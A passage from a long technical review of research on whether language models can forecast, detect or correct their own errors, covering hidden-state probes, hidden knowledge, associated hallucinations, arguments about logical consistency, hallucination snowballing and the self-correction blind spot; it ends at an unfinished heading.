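Kirin then tested whether difficulty could explain this, using 1,164 new questions that all needed three or four steps of deduction. This time the baseline also included six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps. The baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, an improvement of 0.053 over the baseline. The 95% interval for that improvement is −0.006 to 0.109, so the hidden states may add a little to the baseline or nothing.

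#### Two answers to one question

In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. So the opening of an answer contains some information about that particular attempt, and the difficulty of the question does not fully explain the probe's results.

The probe seems to have detected when an answer would reach its conclusion too soon. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the others. The conclusions came after the 48 tokens that the probe had read, so it was detecting an early, wrong conclusion before the model wrote it.

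A reader without access to the hidden states can often see many of the same warning signs in the text. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens, picked the right answer in 72% of the 73 pairs, and a simple classifier based on the words used did so in 75%. Across questions in the first set, DeBERTa scored 0.770, slightly above the probe. But its score dropped to 0.523 when Kirin judged each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last, while the probe scored 0.777. The model has the same text in its context, so it could in principle use these signs too.

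The result has not been shown to extend beyond these puzzles. On school mathematics problems, the probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs, and in 57% with a closely related model. Both figures are compatible with chance, but also with a modest effect, because these tests had few wrong answers or openings that contained little reasoning.

### Acting on the forecast

Kirin tried several ways to use predictions of failure to improve answers, and none of them worked. Pushing the hidden states along directions linked to success, chosen in seven ways, changed the text but did not consistently make it more accurate. Splitting the computation into slightly altered branches found a correct answer in 61% of cases, compared with 75% for drawing the same number of ordinary samples. Ouro can repeat its layers more or fewer times, but giving the extra repetitions to questions the probe marked as hard was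 no better than assigning them at random. Training a small add-on to respond to one of the directions produced no measurable improvement.

These experiments were small, and the test of branches used only four problems. The pushes also used directions from older probes, not the 48-token one. A better method might still succeed.

*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) used predictions of failure to decide when to intervene as a model solved mathematics problems. The model posed questions about its own partial solution. If a probe predicted that the attempt would probably fail, a second copy of the model answered one of the questions and the first copy rewrote the uncertain step. The predictions were reasonably accurate, but the interventions made correct attempts wrong about as often as they corrected wrong ones. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-4B improved from 90.6% to 93.1% on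 school problems and fell from 36.7% to 30.0% on the 30 problems of an AIME competition, with wide margins of error. A likely reason the interventions did not help more is that the second copy has the same gaps in knowledge and skill as the first.

An early forecast can also become redundant once complete answers are available. When Kirin sampled four complete answers to each question, the 48-token probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how well those answers agreed with one another. The main advantage of the early forecast is that it is available before the model generates the rest of the answer.

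### One model's states against another's

The comparisons so far set hidden states against fairly simple descriptions of the question. A stronger baseline, as with length, is the hidden states of another model of similar ability. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they trained probes to predict from the question whether the model's answer would be right. One probe used the model's own states, while the others used the states of the two other models or of a model built to represent text as lists of numbers.

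Over all questions, a model's own states had no general advantage in predicting its errors. Gemma's states did slightly better than the best alternative on factual questions. But they were also usually the best at predicting the other models' errors, so they probably just represent questions well.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. The models were right and wrong on the same questions about four times in five, so a probe that detects whether Gemma knows an answer will usually be right about Llama too. They therefore kept the probes as they were and tested them again on only those questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table gives the AUROC of the probe on the model's own states minus that of the best alternative, as a range over the three models:

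| Dataset | Type | All questions | Questions where the models differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | Facts | −0.005 to +0.017 | +0.016 to +0.032 |
| TriviaQA | Facts | −0.010 to +0.018 | +0.015 to +0.034 |
| HotPotQA | Facts | −0.012 to +0.021 | +0.015 to +0.025 |
| MATH | Mathematics | −0.006 to 0.000 | −0.011 to −0.004 |
| GSM1K | Mathematics | −0.025 to −0.011 | −0.060 to +0.012 |

On factual questions, the model's own states now had a small but statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They had no advantage in mathematics. This makes sense if the advantage comes from memory, because whether a model has stored a fact depends on its own training, while the difficulty of a calculation depends mostly on the problem, and any competent reader can see it.

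On factual questions, the advantage of a model's own states was absent in the early layers, appeared at around layer 10 to 15 and then grew. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept much of their accuracy on facts, so part of what they detect is probably whether the people and things in a question are familiar. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage reappeared on TriviaQA and HotPotQA but not on Mintaka.

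The advantage of predicting a model's errors from its own states, rather than from another model's, may be overstated. On questions that only one of the two models gets right, signs that the other model knows the answer mean that the first model is wrong. A probe on the other model's states can be misled if it treats those signs as evidence that the first model is right. This widens the gap between the two probes without making the first model's own states any more informative.

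#### How much is self-knowledge

The published gaps also allow a rough estimate of the forecasts' absolute performance. Over all factual questions, a probe on the model's own states had an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.80. On the questions where the models differed, its AUROC was only about 0.50 to 0.57 averaged over layers, and at most about 0.59 at the best layer. The probe therefore loses most of its predictive power when another model's success no longer indicates which answers will be right.

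Before the first token, a probe mostly detects whether a question is hard for models of this kind. Information about the model's own answer improves the prediction slightly on factual questions, in line with the gap of about 6 points that Kadavath and colleagues found, but not detectably in mathematics. Llama 3.2 3B may be an exception, but Kazei compared its states with descriptions of the question and not with another model's states, so the large margin could still arise because the states capture difficulty better than the descriptions do. Once reasoning starts, the states also contain information about how the particular attempt is going, though on the one task where researchers have isolated this information, it is largely visible in the text.

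These proportions come from models with at most 32 billion parameters and could differ in the largest current models. They also matter more for judging whether a model has self-knowledge than for preventing errors. A model that declined every question of a kind it usually gets wrong would avoid many false statements without having any information about its own answer. Its remaining errors would mainly be on questions that look easy but depend on a fact it has not learned, where the forecasts are barely better than chance.

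## Whether a model can recognise a wrong answer once it is written

Before a model writes anything, its internal states mostly show whether the question is hard. A written answer gives the model something to check, and recognising a wrong answer can take less knowledge than producing the right one. Someone who has forgotten the capital of Australia may still know that it isn't Sydney.

### Three ways to judge a draft

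The check that needs the least computation uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The product of these probabilities is low for any long answer, so researchers often use their average or the lowest one instead. Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model with no uncertainty about the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

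Another check is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method for this called P(True), which gives the model the question and the answer and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. This separates the truth of the answer from its wording, but the verdict can depend on how researchers ask for it. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) compared the verdicts of several models with the correct labels. Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.754 when "0" stood for a correct answer, but only 0.479, slightly worse than guessing, when "No" did. The same change lowered Qwen2.5-14B's AUROC much less, from 0.838 to 0.802. A model may therefore give a poor verdict because of the response format even when it has the information to judge the answer.

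The third method is to train a probe on the hidden states at the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared all three methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which gave free-form answers under greedy decoding. The probe's results depended on which token it read. In a response such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues used a language model to find this exact answer in each response and probed its last token. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral-7B and then Llama-3-8B, both tuned to follow instructions. WinoBias tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right person even when a gender stereotype points to someone else.

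| Method | TriviaQA | WinoBias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
| P(True) for the exact answer | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.40 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

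The probe at the exact answer did best throughout, but its lead over the token scores was only 0.04 for Llama on trivia. The comparison also favours the probe, because only the probe was trained on labelled answers to similar questions. On WinoBias, for example, a probe could learn to detect sentences that go against a stereotype. It would then predict many errors without information about the answer itself, which may be why the probe at the end of the question already reached 0.80 or more.

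### What the answer adds to the question

A score based only on the question is the same for every answer to it, so if a model samples "Paris" once and "Lyon" once, the score cannot rank them. The model's internal state at the answer can differ between the two. Under greedy decoding, the question already determines the answer, so the answer adds no new information in principle, but it does add computation because the model passes the answer through all its layers and can relate it to the question.

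In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how well a model's internal states predict whether its answer is right before and after it writes the answer. They used the state at the last token of the prompt (the prefill state) and the state at the last token of the answer (the answer state). They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 4B so that both states would predict whether its answers were right, then fitted a probe to each. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, the AUROC was 0.63 for the prefill state and 0.83 for the answer state. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, it was 0.81 and 0.92. These figures are averages over answers the model gave directly and answers it gave after a reasoning trace.

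The smaller gap on BBH is consistent with its difficulty being easier to see from the question. A separate classifier that read only the question reached 0.74 on BBH and 0.53 on MedQA, where an answer depends more on whether the model knows a medical fact. That classifier did not see the model's answers, so its scores cannot show how much of the answer state's advantage comes from visible features of the answer, such as its length.

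Some of the advantage also came from fine-tuning. On MedQA, it raised the answer probe's AUROC by 0.12 and the prefill probe's by at most 0.04, while answer accuracy hardly changed. The answer probe would have scored about 0.71 without fine-tuning, so roughly half of the gap between the two probes was already there. Developers can therefore make correctness easier to read from a model's states without making the model much better at the task.

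The probes were accurate enough to help decide when the model should reason. Alkiek and colleagues had the model answer each question directly, then reason and answer again if the answer probe predicted an error. On MedQA, the model reasoned on 29% of the questions and got 85.7% right. It got 86.2% right when it always reasoned, which took two and a half times as long, and 78.8% when it never reasoned.

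They also used the probe to withhold answers and pass those questions to a person. Withholding 8.7% of the MedQA answers removed 32% of the errors, nearly four times as many as withholding the same number at random would. But by the published figures, nearly half of the withheld answers were right. In five of six settings, using the probe to withhold 10% of answers left fewer errors than using either token probabilities or a trained confidence token.

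### One probe for each skill

If a model's states contained a general signal for "this is wrong", a probe trained on trivia should also detect errors in mathematics. Orgad and colleagues tested this by training probes on each of ten datasets and applying them to the other nine. Most results were above chance, but the probes rarely did better on a new dataset than the lowest token score, which needs no training. Their measure also inflated the results by counting a probe that ranked answers backwards as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7.

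Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills. Those trained on one dataset of factual questions also worked on others, and the same was true for common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate representations of truthfulness. A probe that works well in testing may therefore fail when users ask a different kind of question, as might a model that relied on one of these representations to check its own work.

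### Hidden knowledge

A model may rank a right answer above a wrong one internally and still write the wrong one. Orgad and colleagues found signs of this when they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model did not favour the right answer. Some of these groups were made up of questions chosen because the model's most common answer was wrong, so greedy decoding and majority voting are bound to do badly on them. But selecting the right answer with the probe still meant distinguishing it from many wrong ones.

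Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. They take all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question and score every answer with some method. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that method, is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K is the AUROC within a single question, so a method cannot raise it by detecting that the question is hard. Knowledge counts as perfect if K = 1. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, but the experiments used only one.

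External scoring methods, such as P(True), use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B's scores were:

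| Answer | Correct | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", and when asked, it gives four of the six answers a high probability of being true. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above the four wrong ones. A random ranking would do this one time in 15, and the word "Volvo" in the question may have helped. The probe scores all six answers below 0.5, including "Volvo Buses", so it would reject them all if 0.5 were the threshold for accepting an answer.

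#### The size of the gap

The main study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues took one greedy answer and 1,000 samples, used a language model to mark them, and added the correct answer by hand if it was missing. They trained the probe on questions that shared no subjects or answers with the test questions, so the probe itself could not have learned the tested facts.

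The probe gave a higher K than all three external methods for every model and type of question. The average gap was 40%, which is a relative figure. If the best external method ranked half of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. The models differed widely:

- Gemma-2-9B: 57%
- Mistral-7B: 48%
- Llama-3-8B: 14%
- Qwen3-32B, in a smaller test with 200 samples per question: 12.5%

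P(True) was always the best external method. It did especially well for Llama, so asking the model about each answer revealed much of what the probe found in its states. The definition requires an internal method to beat every possible external one, but the study included only three, none of them trained on labelled answers. A model trained to give better verdicts might close more of the gap. But a better probe might widen it, so Gekhman and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

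#### Answers the model never gives

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in any of the samples. This fell to 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. The result is more striking because the probe was trained on correct answers from greedy decoding, which a model produces easily. Some of these cases could still be luck. If a question has only four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put the correct answer first one time in five.

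Using the probe to choose an answer improved accuracy only slightly when the model had to generate the candidates itself. Averaged over the three smaller models, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly and majority voting 22.0%. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, or 32.0% when correct answers missing from the samples were added by hand. Choosing a correct answer whenever one had been sampled would have reached 44.3% without those additions, so the probe often failed to pick a correct answer that was available. Models of this size have some knowledge they do not express, but on these questions a probe of their internal states also misses many errors.

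### Falsehoods that look like facts

Guesses are the easiest errors to detect. Orgad and colleagues sorted trivia questions by how the model's answers varied over 30 samples and trained probes to recognise each group. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. These probes had to distinguish one group from all the others, which is harder than separating right answers from wrong ones, but the contrast suggests that probes detect repeated errors less easily than guesses.

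Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer an explanation. They distinguish two kinds of false answer:

- An unassociated hallucination has little connection to what the model has learned about the subject. Asked to complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model that knows nothing about her may write "Portland".
- An associated hallucination comes from a real connection that does not answer the question. A model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often occur together in its training data. He was born in Honolulu.

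The same association can also produce true statements, such as that Obama taught law in Chicago. (Cheang and colleagues' example, that he studied there, is wrong.) If a model recalls "Chicago" in the same way in both cases, its states will show that it is recalling something but not whether the result is true. Kazei similarly argues that a model's states must contain the decision to refuse, because the model's computation determines whether it refuses. Correctness, however, depends on how the answer relates to the world, so nothing requires a model to represent it.

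To test this explanation, Cheang and colleagues gave two models 12,293 sentences to complete with facts from Wikidata, a public database. They blocked information about the subject, such as "Barack Obama", from reaching the position where the model predicts the answer. They counted a wrong answer as associated if blocking this information changed the model's probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer. Of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated.

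They trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3-8B:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

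Wikipedia page views, the measure of popularity, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. This supports the view that the probes mostly detect whether the model knows much about the subject. For associated errors, token probability was no better than chance, but the probes did somewhat better, so the model's internal states differed slightly from those behind correct answers. Results for Mistral-7B were similar.

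The sorting method explains part of the contrast. It classes errors as unassociated when the model makes little use of the subject, and as associated when the model uses the subject much as it does for correct answers, so unassociated errors were bound to be easier to detect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their measurements of attention, but add that other measurements, such as the strength of the states at the subject's name, show the same pattern. The last token also appears to be the end of the prompt, before the model has written "Chicago". A probe at the answer itself might do better, because the model could then relate "Chicago" to the word "born".

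Associated errors made up a larger share of errors on well-known subjects. They were about 1% of errors for the least viewed subjects and nearly 30% for the most viewed, where 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. A system that flags obscure subjects would miss the associated errors about well-known ones, and readers may be less suspicious of a false statement about someone famous.

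Training a model to refuse also works less well for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse when its answer would have been an unassociated error. It then refused in 82% of new unassociated cases but only 28% of associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused in only 33% of new associated cases.

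### What hidden states add to the output

A probe can detect errors well and still add little to what a developer could learn from the model's output. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) estimated this overlap for 14 models. On average, controlling for the confidence visible in a model's output removed 60.3% of the probe's signal. The rest could not be recovered from the output, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training.

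In their study of cybersecurity questions, Li and colleagues built a much stronger baseline from the output and the prompt. They fitted a separate predictor to each of five kinds of information, such as the text of the answer, and trained another model to combine the five scores. The version with hidden states added a sixth score and was otherwise the same. Answers to the same prompt never appeared in both the training and test data.

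All four improvements in AUROC were statistically significant, ranging from 0.0016 to 0.0596. The two smallest came from the identifier-recall task, whose design left little room for improvement. Only invented identifiers counted as errors, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counted as right. The same identifiers could also appear in both the training and test data, so the baseline could learn which ones were invented. This works well for catching repeated inventions, but we can learn little from it about errors in general.

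The multiple-choice results are more informative. Hidden states alone scored 0.829 for Qwen and 0.792 for Llama, against 0.820 and 0.747 for the combined baselines. Adding hidden states to Qwen's baseline raised its score to 0.849. That increase slightly overstates the benefit, because one of the five predictors, based on token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers, scored about 0.006 higher alone than the whole baseline.

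When Li and colleagues removed that predictor, Qwen's baseline dropped to 0.568, and adding the hidden states brought it back up to 0.825. The states could therefore replace most of what token probabilities and repeated answers had contributed. This can save computation, since reading the states of one answer takes much less than sampling several. The evidence comes from two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a single subject.

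#### A reversed result

In the first version of *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported that hidden states separated correct from incorrect answers much better than token probability did. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect options across 50 multiple-choice questions, then scored options by how far their hidden states lay along the resulting direction. On school science questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.693 for a small Qwen model, compared with 0.578 for token probability.

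The revised paper has a new title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which contradicts the original conclusion. The change may be due to a weak baseline in the first version, which scored each option by how probable its words were after the question, adjusted for length. A correct option with unusual wording scores badly on this measure even if the model would choose it from a list. Qwen-2.5-7B got only 48% of the science questions right this way, compared with 80% using the direction. The direction may have recovered knowledge that the model could already express when given the options.

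The first version also did not test whether a model can recognise its own mistakes, because the model had not written the options. Servedio et al. (2025) raise a similar concern, that earlier studies often relied on unrealistic synthetic data. When Armstrong and colleagues used the direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to trivia questions, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have reached 46.7%. They attributed the lack of improvement to the difference in format between short options and free-form answers.

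TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, so the most probable answer is often false. Hidden states would be most valuable here, and in the first version a direction fitted to 50 of these questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 28.7% to 80.4%. But for three smaller models, the direction fitted to science questions added only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA, while one fitted to TruthfulQA itself added about 40. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the model may represent resistance to misconceptions separately from ordinary factual correctness. The direction may also have picked up the cautious style common in correct answers to such questions. Testing it on true and false answers written in the same style would help to distinguish these explanations.

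## Whether a model can keep its statements consistent

Contradictions should be easier for a model to catch than false facts, because it needs only the text and an understanding of what the words mean. Noticing that Sydney is not the capital of Australia also takes some knowledge of Australia. Some writers nevertheless argue that a model cannot rule out contradictions even in principle.

### Kinds of consistency

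A set of statements is consistent if all of them could be true at once, whether or not they are true. For example, an answer that gives Lyon as the capital of France throughout is consistent but wrong.

Consistency can fail in different places:

- Within an answer: one line of a solution has 2x = 8 and the next has x = 3.
- Across answers: a model answers "Paris" in one conversation and "Lyon" in another, or changes its answer when the user rewords the question.
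- Between premises and conclusion: the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. Logicians call an argument valid if this is impossible.

You can show that an argument is invalid by describing a countermodel, which is a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, a world that contains only a white cat and a black dog is a countermodel to the argument "All cats are animals, and some animals are black, so some cats are black." *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tests whether language models can build countermodels, among other skills. An argument is valid exactly when its premises and the denial of its conclusion are inconsistent, so a perfect test of consistency would also be a perfect test of validity.

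Comparing statements two at a time is not enough. Consider:

1. Anna is taller than Ben.
2. Ben is taller than Carla.
3. Carla is taller than Anna.

Any two of these three statements can be true together, but no order of heights makes all three true. For example, the first two are true if Anna is the tallest and Carla the shortest. With ten people in such a ring, any nine of the ten statements are consistent, but the full set is not. A model that compared each new sentence with each earlier sentence separately would miss the contradiction. It would have to consider the statements together, which is easy in this case because the contradiction appears as a loop when an arrow is drawn from each taller person to the shorter one.

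### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In their survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li and colleagues call logical inconsistencies in language models "fundamentally unavoidable". They argue that a model cannot verify its own consistency, because of a theorem by Kurt Gödel; that it has no view of the whole, because it writes one token at a time; and that it cannot determine when it will stop. The third reason repeats the halting argument and has the same weaknesses here.

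Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, concerns formal theories. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. If a program can list the axioms, and the theory includes enough arithmetic and is consistent, then it cannot prove its own consistency. The proof for such a theory S goes roughly like this:

1. Numbers can encode proofs, so a sentence about numbers can express a fact about what S proves.
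2. Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove G".
3. If S is consistent, it does not prove G. If it did, S could also confirm that this proof exists, and so prove that G is false.
4. S can carry out the reasoning in step 3 itself, so S proves "if S is consistent, then G".
5. If S also proved that it is consistent, it would therefore prove G, which step 3 rules out.

Li and colleagues apply Gödel's theorem to language models by treating them as "complex formal systems". But a language model has no axioms, and its outputs are not theorems. If we counted every text it could produce as a theorem, the resulting theory would be inconsistent, because under plain sampling every finite text has some chance of appearing, including both "Paris is the capital of France" and its denial. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent theories.

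Even if a model were a suitable formal theory, the theorem would not show that contradictions are unavoidable. It describes theories that contain no contradictions but cannot prove this about themselves. A different theory may be able to prove that they are consistent. Standard set theory, for example, proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent.

#### Checking one answer

A user who wants a consistent answer only needs the sentences in that answer not to contradict each other, which doesn't require a proof that the model will never contradict itself. An answer has a finite number of sentences, and how hard it is to check their consistency depends on the logic needed to express them.

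Propositional logic combines simple statements with words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". Consistency is decidable here, because a program can try every combination of true and false. Ten simple statements have 1,024 combinations, and fifty have about 10¹⁵. Better methods don't try every combination and can often handle far larger cases, but no known method is fast on every case.

First-order logic adds "every", "some" and relations between things. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every set of such statements, whether it is consistent. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but may never end if the set is consistent. Many restricted kinds of first-order statement are still fully decidable, including the comparisons of height.

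For ordinary answers, translating sentences into logic is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability. "The shop is open" and "The shop is closed" contradict each other only if they refer to the same shop at the same time. A checker has to work out from context whether they do, and a language model may get it wrong.

### Writing one token at a time

Consistency does not require foresight of the complete text, though Li and colleagues also argue that a model cannot check consistency as it writes because it lacks this foresight. If everything written so far could be true together, then there is some possible situation in which it is all true, and any further statement is either true or false in that situation. A writer can therefore always continue consistently by adding either the statement or its denial. For example, after "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Carla", the writer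 must avoid "Carla is taller than Anna" but can write "Carla is not taller than Anna".

A model can fail to check correctly whether a new statement fits with its earlier ones, because the check may take more steps than a single pass through the layers allows. A reasoning trace or a second look at a draft can supply some of the extra steps.

Foresight matters more for truth than for consistency. Once a writer has stated something false, the only ways to stay consistent may be to retract it or to add more falsehoods that fit it.

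### How an early error spreads

Researchers call the second outcome snowballing. The best-known experiments on it are in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested two models that are now old, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. The paper introduced 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three types: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

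These questions take several steps to work out, but GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98% of the time. They had to choose that word in one pass, and it then stayed in the text. GPT-4 got only 17% of the questions right and ChatGPT 40%. After a wrong answer, they always tried to justify it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685.

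Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about its false claims in a new conversation, for example whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models had written these claims to support an answer they had already given, but could reject most of them when asked about them separately. Many of these errors therefore did not come from missing knowledge.

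The percentages depend on the test design. All the numbers were prime, and the correct answer to all the remaining questions was "No", so a model that always answered the other way would score zero whatever its ability. The claims in the follow-up test were false, so a tendency to reject claims would have raised the recognition rates. GPT-4's separate answers about the same numbers were still clearly inconsistent.

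Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. They then answered all the senator questions correctly, and got at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions wrong. When GPT-4 still reached a wrong answer, about 95% of the responses contained a snowballed falsehood, because an early mistake in the reasoning can have the same effect as an early "Yes". Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference.

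Zhang and colleagues suggest that models continue a false answer because their training favours text that fits its context. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes, more simply, that a false statement in the context strengthens the model's learned association with related falsehoods. For example, mentioning *The Lion King* makes the model more likely to write "Elton John", whether or not he belongs in the answer. If this is right, a model's errors can agree with one another even if the model doesn't represent consistency at all.

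*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) looked for snowballing in longer factual answers by comparing how often claims were unsupported after an unsupported claim with how often they were unsupported after a supported one. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.28 in the smallest model to 2.85 in the largest. At a ratio of 2.85, if 10% of claims after a supported claim were unsupported, 28.5% of claims after an unsupported one would be.

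Errors may cluster just because some topics are obscure. Among answers with at least one supported claim and one error, the ratios fell to between 1.08 and 1.71. This restriction controls for topics the model knows nothing about, but not for answers that move from a familiar part of a subject to an unfamiliar one. It also lowers the ratio, because requiring a supported claim in every answer breaks up runs of errors. So the true effect of one error on the next could be smaller or larger than these ratios suggest. A higher ratio in larger models also doesn't mean they make more errors, since the ratio can rise when errors after supported claims become rarer.

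### Errors in the model's own text

To avoid snowballing, a model has to notice its error and correct it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models correct errors less readily in their own text than in a user's. He took a question and a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, and put the wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Only the markers of who was speaking changed between the two versions.

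The blind spot is the share of a model's success that disappears when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot was 64.5% over 14 open models without reasoning traces, on errors ranging from trivial slips to faulty solutions of competition problems. In a smaller comparison with commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

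So the models could often correct the error, but they usually carried on or stopped instead. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. But every test answer contained an error, so this result doesn't show whether "Wait" would also lead models to abandon correct answers.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for training chat models, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a model on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models tended to behave differently, and for several of them a word of this kind was the most common first token after an inserted error. The 64.5% average is therefore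 not a good estimate for current reasoning models.

The two conditions differ in where the text appears as well as who wrote it. After a user's message, the model starts a new reply and its task is to respond to that message, whereas after its own statement it is in the middle of a reply or at the end of one. Tsui found a direction in the hidden states of two models that reflects this difference, and pushing the states along it made the models correct more of their own errors. He attributes the effect to conversational role, since the design cannot separate authorship from position.

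Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own. Tsui therefore collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. These rates are lower than the recognition rates that Zhang and colleagues found, probably because their test isolated a single simple claim, while Tsui's models had to find the fault in a whole solution or answer. Presenting the text as a user's therefore helps models catch some errors, but they left most of these natural errors uncorrected either way.

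It is still unclear why a model has more difficulty correcting its own text than text from another source. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that several training methods improve self-correction but do not explain this difficulty, and that repeated self-revision can make an answer worse.

### Judging whether a conclusion follows

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tested ten models on validity directly, by giving them premises and a conclusion and asking whether the conclusion followed. The Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models were right 81% to 91% of the time when they answered immediately. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, all ten were right more than 89% of the time, and several more than 97%.

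Some of the errors came from the content of the arguments. Models are more likely to reject a valid argument if its conclusion is false, as in "All birds can fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly." Reasoning reduced this bias in every model. The bias also appears in the hidden states, where validity and plausibility lie along similar directions. Pushing the states towards plausibility makes a model more likely to judge an argument valid.

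#### A model that always answers yes

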